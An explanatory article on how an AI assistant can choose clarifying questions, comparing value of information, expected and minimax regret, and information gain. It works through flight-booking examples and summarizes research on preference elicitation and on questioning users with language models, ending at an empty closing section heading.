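# Should AI assistants ask clarifying questions to reduce decision regret or to reduce uncertainty about the user?

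## Two ways to score a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user before acting on a request that leaves something open, as most requests do. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a flight to London without mentioning a budget, a preferred departure time or a view on layovers. Even a very capable assistant has to either guess these details from what it already knows about the user or ask, and every question takes some of the user's time and patience.

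An assistant that asks questions needs a way to choose them and to decide when to stop. Researchers have based such rules on two scores. Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user. The value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve the assistant's final action. A question can score well on one and zero on the other. Statisticians and decision theorists developed both scores in the 1950s and 1960s to choose among scientific experiments, and a question to a user is mathematically a small experiment.

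### The assistant's problem

Dong and colleagues set the problem out in a few symbols. The assistant has a set of possible actions, each written *a*. It cannot observe the user's preferences, written θ (theta), which here include facts about the user's situation that settle what is best for that user. A utility function U(θ, a) is a numerical scale of how good action *a* is for a user with preferences θ. The assistant's belief *b* attaches a probability b(θ) to each set of preferences that the user might have, and each question costs an amount *c*. If the assistant acts without asking, it does best to pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the belief:

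EU(a) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

V(b) = maxₐ EU(a)

Suppose the assistant can book one of two flights. The cheap flight is worth 100 to a user who has no deadline the next morning and 0 to a user who has one, since that user would miss the deadline. The early flight is worth 80 to either user. The assistant estimates from the user's past trips that the probability of a deadline is 0.1. The cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 and the early flight has 80, so an assistant that asks nothing books the cheap one.

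The calculation requires measuring the value of a flight and the burden of a question on the same scale. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) supplies much of the mathematics in this field, argued that people can often find such a scale. A clinic director can use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a new drug and what is lost by testing it further. A scientist who would make ten more observations to cut the squared error of an estimate by one unit has set an exchange rate between labour and accuracy. It is harder to see what determines the rate between a user's irritation and a missed meeting. Dong and colleagues assume a penalty per question and try several values, while *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set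 it.

### Many preferences, one best action

Real uncertainty about a user usually covers more than two possibilities. Suppose the cheap flight could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the user, depending on how badly a late arrival would hurt, while the early flight is still worth 80. The cheap flight is best for users who value it above 80, and the early flight is best for those who value it below 80. Infinitely many utility functions thus fall into two regions, each with a single best action. The assistant needs to know only which region the user is in, so whether the user values the cheap flight at 85 or 97 doesn't affect the booking.

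Raiffa and Schlaifer drew the same picture for three actions, plotting the utility of each against the unknown quantity. The highest curve at any point marks the best action there. Learning the quantity's value is worth the gap between the two actions' curves at that value if it makes the decision-maker switch actions, and nothing if the original choice is still best.

Suppose the user is also equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and both flights have only aisle seats left. Deadline and seat preference together make four possible users, but there are still only two regions, because the seat preference doesn't affect which flight is better. The regions depend on the available options as well as the user. If a window seat came free, each region would split in two and the seat question would start to matter.

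### Regret and the value of perfect information

Regret, in the sense used in decision theory, is the utility lost by taking an action instead of the one that is best for the user's true preferences. Write M(θ) for the utility of the best action for a user with preferences θ. Then

R(θ, a) = M(θ) − U(θ, a)

and the expected regret of an action is its regret averaged over the assistant's belief. For the two flights the figures are these:

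| | Utility, no deadline | Utility, deadline | Expected utility | Regret, no deadline | Regret, deadline | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 8 |
| Early flight | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 18 |

Expected utility and expected regret add up to 98 in both rows, and this is no accident. Averaging the definition of regret over the belief gives

ER(a) = E[M(θ)] − EU(a)

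and the term E[M(θ)] is the same whichever action the assistant takes. The action with the lowest expected regret is therefore always the action with the highest expected utility. For the choice of a flight, the talk of regret adds nothing.

It does add something for the choice of a question. The constant 98 is what an assistant would achieve on average if it learned the truth before booking: 100 in the nine cases out of ten without a deadline, and 80 in the tenth, when it switches to the early flight. The expected value of perfect information is the gain over acting now, 98 − 90 = 8. In symbols, with a′ for the best action under the present belief,

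EVPI = E[M(θ)] − V(b) = E[M(θ)] − EU(a′) = ER(a′)

so the expected regret of the best current action *is* the expected value of perfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved the equality, calling regret "opportunity loss", and later writers have rediscovered it under other labels. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives both names, value of perfect information and Bayesian regret, to the same expression. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use it to model when people ask one another for clarification.

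Expected regret equals the value of the question only for the best action under the assistant's current beliefs. An assistant about to book the early flight has an expected regret of 18, but a question about the deadline is worth only 8 to an assistant that chooses well. The other 10 comes from choosing the wrong flight given what the assistant already believes, and it can fix that by comparing the expected outcomes of the flights, without asking the user.

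Nine times in ten, the user has no deadline and the assistant books what it would have booked anyway, so the answer gains nothing. One time in ten, the answer saves 80, which makes the average saving 8. Regret thus depends on whether the answer changes the decision. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) makes this dependence exact by deriving regret from the covariance between the unknown quantity and the decision that would be best if one knew it. It also proves that regret cannot exceed the size of that covariance. For the deadline, the informed assistant collects 90 from the cheap flight on average, and would collect 90 × 0.9 = 81 if its bookings were unrelated to the flight's value. The covariance is therefore 9, just above the regret of 8. For the seat preference, the covariance and the regret are both 0, because the informed assistant makes the same booking either way.

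Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who developed the theory of information value in the 1960s, defined the value of perfect information as the most a decision-maker would pay for it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses that definition and notes that this price generally differs from the gain in expected utility. The two are equal when the penalty for asking is simply subtracted from utility, as it is in the assistant's problem.

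### What a single question is worth

Few questions reveal everything. The value of a question *q* is the average, over its possible answers *y*, of how well the assistant could do after hearing the answer, less how well it can do now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b after y) − V(b)

Suppose the assistant asks whether the trip is for work, and that everyone with a morning deadline is travelling for work, along with a third of everyone else. Four users in ten will answer yes, and one in four of those has a deadline. For this group the cheap flight has an expected utility of 75, so the assistant books the early flight instead, which has a utility of 80. The six who answer no cannot have a deadline, so the assistant books them the cheap flight, which has a utility of 100. The average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92, which makes the question worth 2. Expected regret also falls by 2, from 8 to 6. Raiffa and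 Schlaifer showed that the value of any experiment equals the reduction in expected regret.

If two thirds of the users without a deadline travel for work and the other numbers stay the same, the question has no value. A yes then raises the probability of a deadline only from 0.10 to about 0.14, and the cheap flight remains the better choice until that probability passes 0.20. The assistant books the same flight whatever the user replies, even though the question bears directly on the one fact that matters.

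Before costs, no question has a negative value to an assistant that reasons correctly, since it can disregard the answer, but many do once costs are subtracted. Dong and colleagues' rule is to ask the question with the highest net value, and to act once no question has a positive one. At a cost of 3, the deadline question nets 5 and the work question loses 1. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on research design that shares its main title with Dong and colleagues' article, points out that the value of perfect information is a ceiling on the expected gain from any source of new information. Here that ceiling is 8, so the assistant need not evaluate any question that costs more. The formula is myopic because it values each question as if it were the last one before the assistant acts, which leaves out any value a question has in setting up a better one.

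### Regret without probabilities

All these figures depend on the probability of 0.1, which the assistant may have little reason to trust. Maximum regret doesn't require a probability. An action's maximum regret is its largest regret over all the preferences the user might still have, and minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret of any available action. The cheap flight has a maximum regret of 80, which occurs if the user has a deadline. The early flight has a maximum regret of 20, which occurs if the user has none. An assistant that minimizes maximum regret therefore books the early flight, while one that minimizes expected regret books the cheap one.

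The disagreement can be large. Even if the probability of a deadline were one in a thousand, the minimax choice would still be the early flight, because the calculation does not use probabilities. We can also score a question by how much its answer reduces minimax regret. Once the user says whether there is a deadline, the assistant can book the best flight with certainty, so the answer reduces minimax regret from 20 to 0. Several algorithms for elicitation, which means learning a person's preferences by asking questions, choose their questions this way.

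The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Savage (1972) gave it the form used here, which limits regret, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The rule suited statisticians who thought it meaningless to attach a probability to an unknown state of the world. Savage also followed Wald in allowing a random choice between actions. An assistant that chose at random, booking the cheap flight with probability one fifth, would lower its greatest expected loss from 20 to 16. Few users would want their flights chosen at random, and without randomization the figure remains 20. Savage had turned against the rule by the revised edition, whose preface lists minimax rules among the devices he considered ill-founded. His reason was that personal probabilities are the right basis for choice under uncertainty. This reason has less force when an assistant must use someone else's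 probabilities, or numbers that a language model has produced on request.

### Scoring the same questions in bits

Information gain starts from entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced for the theory of communication:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

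IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y) · H(b after y)

The seat preference is a fair coin, so the seat question resolves 1 bit. The deadline is a lopsided coin, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the question about it resolves only 0.47 bits. With the work question in its more useful version, the two scores compare as follows:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer a window or an aisle seat? | 1.00 | 0 |
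| Do you have a deadline tomorrow morning? | 0.47 | 8 |
| Is this trip for work? | 0.14 | 2 |

An assistant that maximizes information gain asks about the seat first, even though it has only aisle seats to offer, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. If every utility in the example were a thousand times larger, the deadline question would be worth 8,000 but would still resolve 0.47 bits. Dong and colleagues object to information gain because it takes no direct account of what is at stake, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that it can score questions highly even when they have no bearing on the task.

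An assistant that scores questions by information gain also has trouble deciding when to stop asking. The gain is measured in bits, which have no natural conversion to a user's patience, so the assistant cannot work out whether a question's gain outweighs its burden on the user. In practice, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe, designers who use this score often let the assistant ask until it reaches a fixed number of questions or a set level of confidence. Someone has to choose that limit, and the right choice depends on the stakes.

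Even for a single question, the two scores peak at different probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of a deadline. The value of the deadline question is the smaller of 80p and 20(1 − p). It peaks at 16 when *p* is 0.2, where the two flights have equal expected utility. Entropy peaks at one bit when *p* is 0.5. The assistant is then most uncertain about the user, but the question is worth only 10 because the assistant already clearly favours the early flight.

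Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. According to the history in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), David Blackwell had already compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, and Morris DeGroot later extended entropy and information gain to arbitrary losses. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, still found no general agreement on what counts as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

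DeGroot's extension shows that the two scores belong to one family. If an assistant's only task is to assign a probability to each kind of user it might be serving, and its utility is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true kind, its best policy is to report its actual belief. This gives an average utility of −H(b). With perfect information, it would assign probability 1 to the truth and have a utility of 0. The value of perfect information is the difference, H(b), so for this assistant information gain equals the value of information. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) derives Shannon's entropy from this logarithmic loss and variance from squared error.

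*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out a more general theorem by Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica. Any measure of uncertainty equals the expected loss from uncertainty in some decision problem, provided that the measure is zero when the truth is certain and that getting an answer never raises it on average. Scoring questions in bits therefore amounts to treating the assistant's job as describing its user. That may be a fair substitute for the real task when nobody knows what the assistant will have to do next, but it is a poor one when the assistant has to book one of two flights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the related point that when outcomes can be better or worse by degrees, serving the user well is not just a matter of finding out what the user intends.

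### Other meanings of regret

In ordinary speech regret is a feeling, and one branch of decision theory studies it that way. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell considered people who learn after a choice that another option would have turned out better, and asked whether this could explain why they depart from standard expected utility theory. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year. In his next paper on the subject, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), Bell used "decision regret" for what people may pay a premium to avoid.

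The regret in the flight table is a shortfall in utility, which the user need not feel. A user without a deadline who gets the early flight has lost 20, even if they never see the cheap fare. Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the person must find out how much they had lost.

The term "regret" is also used in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a long series of choices and learns from each result. There, cumulative regret is the total shortfall over all the rounds, usually against the best single choice in hindsight, and it measures how quickly the program learns. The regret of a booking concerns a single decision, made after any questions the assistant asks.

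There are three main views of which clarifying questions an assistant should ask. The first is that it should learn the user's preferences as fully as it can, because it will need them for choices that nobody has listed yet. The second is that it should ask only questions whose answers could change its action, and only when the expected or worst-case improvement is worth the user's trouble. The third is that some questions ask for permission, such as whether it may charge the user's card, and the assistant must ask these whatever reply it expects, even if the answer would barely reduce uncertainty or regret.

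## The case for learning the user's preferences in full

Learning a user's preferences in full prepares an assistant for choices it has not met yet. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the need for this with Alice, who is setting up a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's weights for price and stops until it picks the flight she wants from the current list, a nonstop one for $7. She never sets a weight for overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picks one. From the next list, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

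Once the program had determined how much Alice disliked stops, asking about overnight flights could not improve the first booking, because the nonstop flight was the best choice whatever she answered. Her answer would still have reduced the program's uncertainty about her and prevented the mistake on the second list.

### How an information-gain questioner works

An assistant that chooses questions by information gain predicts how likely each answer to each possible question is, then computes the expected fall in entropy for each question. It asks the question with the largest expected fall, updates its belief by Bayes' rule after the reply, and repeats the process. It stops when its uncertainty falls below a threshold, when no remaining question has a positive expected gain, or when it reaches a fixed limit on questions.

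*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a questioner of this kind for medical chatbots. The program looks up the symptoms from a patient's message in a knowledge graph, here a database of diagnoses and their symptoms. It retrieves up to eight candidate diagnoses and gives them equal probabilities. It then considers the symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, and each yes or no answer about a symptom rules out the diagnoses that don't fit.

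Eight equally likely diagnoses amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. If four of them cause a fever, asking about fever leaves four candidates whichever way the patient answers, so it removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If only one causes a rash, asking about a rash has a one in eight chance of settling the diagnosis and otherwise leaves seven candidates, so it removes about 0.54 bits on average. The program therefore asks about the fever first.

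The program stops when one diagnosis has a probability above 0.95, when no symptom has a positive gain, or after five questions. When two diagnoses remain, each has a probability of 0.5, so in practice the program reaches the 0.95 threshold only when one is left.

Abbasian and colleagues tested the program on 1,034 synthetic patients, withholding symptoms that it could recover only by asking. Five language models then made the diagnosis. With the patients' answers, they ranked the exact diagnosis first in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 11% when they had only the original message or a rephrased version. Accuracy on the broad category of illness improved much less, from 75%–84% to about 90%. The results show how much the missing symptoms mattered, but they are weaker evidence that information gain is a good way to choose questions, because neither comparison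 involved asking the patient anything. The simulated patients also answered every question correctly.

### Questions that people can answer

The same information gain has a second formula, which starts from the answer instead of the user:

IG(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer given θ)]

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the user's preferences, and it comes from the user's difficulty in answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the assistant cannot predict but the user can easily give.

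Roboticists tried a simpler score before this one. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to choose between two trajectories of a simulated car and inferred each person's reward function, the usual name in robotics for a utility function over behaviour. They selected each pair by volume removal, which favours the question that should rule out the largest share of the reward functions still possible. Their program learned faster than programs without active question selection.

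*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in volume removal. A question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, even though the user can only pick at random. The method had worked in practice because the search tended to settle on another, locally good pair. Even then, the options could be too close to tell apart. For example, a robot learning how fast to move would halve the range from 0 to 10 metres per second by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

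Information gain avoids this by subtracting the user's own uncertainty about the answer from the assistant's. With identical options, both are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. With a pair that splits the possible users into two equal groups, each with a clear preference, the assistant's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the user's is 0, so the gain is 1 bit. Some later methods for language models drop the user's uncertainty from the calculation by assuming that users with the same preferences always give the same answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) keeps it and reports large improvements over earlier approaches.

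Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the program learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. The proof relies on diminishing returns: on average, an answer adds no more information after other answers than it would have added before them. The value of information lacks this property. Take the version of the work question that is worth nothing because two thirds of the users without a deadline also travel for work. Suppose the assistant has three questions like this, with independent answers among users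 who have no deadline. A single "no" rules out a deadline, while three "yes" answers raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.27, enough to make the early flight the better choice. The three questions together are worth about 2.7, but any one or two are worth nothing. A myopic assistant that chooses questions by their value of information therefore never asks the first, while one that chooses by information gain does, because the question gains 0.05 bits.

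Their rule ends the questioning when no question's gain exceeds its cost. They proved this rule optimal, but it requires the cost to be expressed in bits. In their simulations, they set the cost so that the questions would end roughly when the program's estimate of the user's preferences levelled off. That ties the cost to the program's rate of learning, which may have little to do with how much the questions bother the user.

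### Asking before the options are known

Mindermann and colleagues address Alice's problem by asking her about flights she would not buy. Their program shows her a small set of reward functions, each with the flight it would pick, and asks which is best. One question sets the weight on stops to zero, which leaves her to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best on the list, but choosing the daytime flight shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight, a preference that the nonstop flight had hidden.

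The researchers tested the method on simulated users with a million possible reward functions. The program asked 20 questions about one list of 100 flights, and the researchers measured its regret on 100 other lists. Questions chosen by information gain left much less regret than random questions, and less than the earlier method, inverse reward design, in which the designer picks one reward function from the whole range and the program works out what that choice implies. Reducing uncertainty was a means to good choices on unseen lists, but it did not guarantee them. When the true reward function included interactions between features and the program assumed a simple weighted sum, the program became confident but its regret stayed high.

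The program chose its questions without knowing what the later lists would contain or how much harm a bad booking would do. The main practical argument for information gain is that it doesn't require this knowledge. Calculating the value of information requires a utility for every available action and every kind of user, which an assistant cannot supply for actions that nobody has listed. A fuller model of the user can also serve many later requests, so the effort of answering the questions is spread over all of them.

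The user can also inspect such a model. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to a news reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate statistical model kept a weight for each feature and picked the comparison with the highest information gain, which GPT-4 turned into an ordinary question. About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes and then chose one from each of 15 pairs of real articles. The full system learned to predict their choices fastest, and did better than a version in which GPT-4 picked the questions and one in which GPT-4 made the predictions from answers to the same kind of question.

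Handa and colleagues point out that the weights show how much each feature contributes to a prediction, which is hard to see with a language model alone. When the researchers asked people to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted people's choices poorly. Users therefore cannot skip the questions by writing down their preferences. The result also suggests a limit to the value of seeing the weights, because a user who misjudges the importance of science news may not notice that the model has that weight wrong.

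### The whole utility function or one request

Many systems that reduce uncertainty about the user try to find out what one request means rather than learn a utility function. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) estimates how unclear a request is from the disagreement between language models. Five different models each answer a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops". A program then groups answers with similar meanings and computes the entropy of the groups.

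The system treats an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that it should ask. Yang and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 and the threshold is met whenever even one model disagrees. The rule is crude when used alone. It flags 78% of requests in one benchmark where 62% need clarification, and 73% in another where 88% do. The system therefore uses another model to judge whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model to resolve any conflict between the two signals. The signals conflicted on 52% of the training examples.

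To choose a question, the system drafts three candidates and simulates a reply to each. The five models then answer the request again given each reply, and the system keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. This can take 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues use the procedure only to produce about 10,000 training examples. A small model trained on these examples makes the decision in a single pass.

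They also trained a version on questions selected without information gain. On one benchmark, 43% of its questions asked about the right missing detail, compared with 55% for the version that used information gain. On another, the figures were 51% and 72%. This is better evidence for the score than the medical results are, because both versions ask questions and differ only in how their training questions were selected. But the benchmarks compare each question with a reference question, and do not measure whether the user got a better answer.

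In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions whose answers raise the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. An agent with this model's help completed simulated customer-service tasks 17.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without any questions. When they rewarded the model for questions that another language model judged good, the success rate fell to 13.2%.

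Results like these support asking about a goal that the user already has in mind, but they provide little evidence about the value of learning someone's preferences in full. Five models may agree on a list of popular coffee shops, giving an entropy of zero, without any information that this user avoids crowds. The arguments from future choices and from reuse are also much weaker here, since the meaning of one request may have no bearing on the next.

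Information gain comes closest to measuring what the user needs when the task is to work out what a request means. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used it to choose questions that would identify the help page a customer wanted or the species of a bird from a description. In simulation, asking up to five questions more than doubled accuracy. If every wrong page is equally useless, narrowing down the possibilities also improves the assistant's choice.

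### What the answer is for

The main objection to information gain is still that it ignores what the answer is for. In Abbasian and colleagues' program, a symptom that divides the diagnoses into two equal groups gains 1 bit, whether the groups are two kinds of throat infection with much the same treatment or one of them consists of heart conditions. The program also judged whether a food was safe for a particular patient. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the answering model, asking questions raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.3%, but the number of unsafe foods judged safe rose from 5 to 26 out of 186. With the other four models, that number fell or stayed the same. Entropy over the patient's possible conditions does not distinguish between needlessly restricting a food and approving a dangerous one.

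Learning a user's preferences in full also takes many questions. A yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, and identifying one of a million equally likely reward functions takes about 20 bits, so an assistant would need to ask at least 20 such questions. Few people would answer 20 questions to book one flight, particularly if most of their answers didn't change the booking.

The best reply is that information gain is an easier substitute when utilities are hard to estimate. To compute the value of a question, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model rate how well each proposed action would suit each hypothetical user, before and after each simulated reply. Any error in those ratings can distort the choice of question. Calculating information gain requires only the probabilities of the hypotheses and of the answers. The assistant therefore has less to estimate, but it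 may not need less computing time, since Deng and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable for open-ended goals and train their model to approximate it.

The quality of the substitute depends on what the belief covers. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that chooses questions by information gain, and more informative questions give it a better chance of finding the customer's preferred product. An assistant whose hypotheses are the products in a shop has little reason to ask about anything unrelated to the purchase. Likewise, the flight assistant would never have asked about window seats if its designer had left seat preferences out of the belief. A designer who restricts the hypotheses has already made a rough judgement of what matters, so the assistant needs no explicit utilities. That judgement is much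 harder for an assistant that will serve one person across tasks nobody has listed, where the case for learning preferences in full is otherwise strongest.

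## The case for asking what lowers the worst possible loss

An assistant that knows which options are available can often find the best one while knowing very little about the user. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, used this observation to design a questioning method for programs that recommend products such as rental cars. The method doesn't require data on how common each type of user is. The program considers every utility function that fits the user's answers so far and calculates the most the user could lose by accepting its recommendation. It asks more questions only while that possible loss is too large. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had already aimed to reduce minimax regret with as few questions as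 possible.

### How the questioning works

The calculation resembles a game against an adversary. The program picks an action *a*. The adversary then picks a rival action *r*, and any preferences θ that the user's answers still allow, to make the program's choice look as bad as possible. With Θ for the set of preferences that remain possible,

R(a, r) = max over θ in Θ of [U(θ, r) − U(θ, a)]

MR(a) = max over r of R(a, r)

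MMR = min over a of MR(a)

R(a, r) is the most the user could lose by getting *a* instead of *r*. MR(a) is the maximum regret of *a*, and MMR is the minimax regret. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Find the action with the least maximum regret, and the adversary's best rival to it.
2. If that maximum regret is below a tolerance set in advance, recommend the action and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask a question.
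4. Discard every utility function that contradicts the answer, and return to step 1.

Suppose that an assistant booking a trip knows only a range for the value of each option to the user:

| Option | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Early flight | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Night train | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Direct flight (sold out) | 0 | 150 | – |

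The early flight has the least maximum regret. In the worst case, it is worth 70 to the user and the cheap flight is worth 100, so choosing it would lead to a regret of 30. Because the cheap flight is the alternative that could cause the most regret, the assistant asks whether it is worth more than 50. If the user says no, the early flight is certainly the best option and the assistant stops asking questions. It still doesn't know whether the train is worth 10 or 60, but it doesn't need to, because the early flight is better either way.

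If the user says yes, the early flight's maximum regret stays at 30, because the cheap flight could still be worth 100. The assistant then asks whether the cheap flight is worth more than 75. If the answer is no, the early flight's maximum regret falls to 5, and if it is yes, the cheap flight becomes the new choice, with a maximum regret of 15.

These are bound queries, yes-or-no questions about whether a utility value is above a given number. Few people can state how much they value a flight as a number, so Boutilier and colleagues instead ask users to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. For example, a user might choose between a particular car and a lottery that gives the best possible car with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4. If the best car scores 1 and the worst scores 0, a user who takes the guaranteed car values it at more than 0.6.

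### Two rules for choosing the question

The car-rental problem that Boutilier and colleagues used has about 62 billion possible configurations, far too many to ask about one by one. Their program treats the utility of a car as a sum of terms, each of which depends on at most five features, so it can ask about the value of one small combination of features at a time. This leaves at most a few hundred values to ask about. Boutilier and colleagues compared several rules for picking the next one.

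The "halve largest gap" rule picks the value with the widest remaining range and asks whether the true figure lies above the midpoint. Either answer halves the range. The rule shrinks uncertainty everywhere, much like the information-gain questioners, and it comes with a guarantee. After

n log₂(m/ε)

questions, minimax regret is no greater than ε. Here *n* is the number of utility values that the program is unsure of, and *m* is its starting uncertainty about the total utility of a product, which it finds by adding up the widest range in each term.

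Suppose the program recommends the product with the highest possible utility. No other product can be worth more than that figure, and the recommended product can fall short of it by at most *m*, so the regret is at most *m*. Every *n* questions cut *m* at least in half, so after *kn* questions the regret is at most m/2ᵏ, which reaches ε when *k* is log₂(m/ε).

Under the "current solution" rule, the program considers only its own recommendation and the adversary's rival. Of the values that make up these two products' utility, it asks about the one with the widest range, again at the midpoint. An answer that raises the lowest possible value of part of the recommendation, or lowers the highest possible value of part of the rival, reduces the possible loss between the two. The opposite answer leaves that loss unchanged, as happened when the user valued the cheap flight above 50, so the rule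 has no guarantee like the one for halving gaps.

In the travel example, an assistant that halves the largest gap first asks about the direct flight, because its range of 150 is the widest. That flight is sold out, so the answer can't affect the booking. An assistant that follows the current-solution rule first asks about the cheap flight and never asks about the direct one.

### Tests on cars and houses

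Boutilier and colleagues tested the rules on car rental and house buying, with 45 simulated users for each. They drew each user's true utility values at random from the starting ranges, and the users answered every question accurately. In one version, all values in a range were equally likely, and in another, values near the middle were more likely.

The car-rental model had 150 utility values, and minimax regret started at about 18% of the best car's utility. The current-solution rule reduced it to under 2% in 80 questions and almost to zero within 160. In the house-buying problem, which had about 48 million configurations, the rule reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap was slower in both problems, and much slower for cars. For cars, that method is guaranteed to reduce regret from 18% to 2% only after at least 475 questions, since 150 × log₂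 9 is about 475 and *m* is at least as large as the starting regret.

Gap-halving did worse because it ignores which products exist. The value of a luxury car with a four-cylinder engine may be very uncertain, but asking about it is useless if no agency rents one. Boutilier and colleagues also tried a compromise that finds the available product with the most uncertain total utility and asks about its widest range. On cars, this did much better than plain gap-halving, which supports their explanation, but still fell well short of the current-solution rule. Most existing products are not serious candidates for a given user, so questions about them are wasted too.

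On artificial problems, which were small enough, the researchers computed how much every possible question would lower minimax regret, averaged over its two answers. The current-solution rule reduced regret nearly as fast as always asking the question with the largest average reduction.

The advantage depends on the problem. No rule can beat the gap-halving guarantee if a product's utility is a simple sum over its features, every value has an equally wide range, and any combination of features is available. Every value matters in that case, so the program can't skip any of them.

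The same approach can limit questions about what a user's words mean. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani consider a buyer who wants a "safe" car, a word that a parent and a fast driver may define very differently. If the program learns that this buyer's definition requires side airbags, and that no car in the buyer's price range has them, it can recommend a car without learning the rest of the definition.

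Eighty questions are still far too many for someone renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 may be a lot for consumer choices, but argue that high-stakes decisions justify the effort. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, got better results with fewer questions on a revised car-rental model. Most of their rules reduced regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions, averaged over 20 simulated users. Their program could also ask which of two partial descriptions of a car the user prefers, which is easier to answer than a question about a gamble. These comparisons worked well for the first ten questions or so, but did worse than bound queries when used alone.

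### Decisions made in sequence

Many tasks involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the options available later. The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, in which a program moves between states, takes an action in each and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. To find the best policy, a program would ordinarily need to know the user's reward for every action in every state.

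Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the current-solution rule to this setting. Their program finds the policy with the least maximum regret and the adversary's rival policy. It then multiplies the range of each unknown reward by how often either policy would collect it, and asks about the reward with the largest product. The product is zero for a reward in a state that neither policy visits, however uncertain that reward is.

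They generated 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, which gave 50 rewards to learn. The regret-led rule found a provably optimal policy in under 100 questions on average. By then, the ranges of the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original total. Gap-halving cut that total to 15.6%, which revealed far more about the user, but it lowered regret more slowly. The regret-led rule asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about each of a few important ones.

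The other test concerned a computing system that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 900 rewards, and each answer requires a server to run a heavy simulation to calculate an allocation's value. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 107 different rewards, or 12% of the total.

The 67.8% figure is strong evidence that an assistant can choose well without knowing its user well. It also shows how much the assistant would still have to learn if the user gave it a different task. In the travel example, the assistant that stopped after one question would have to start again if someone returned a ticket for the direct flight.

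### What the simulations leave out

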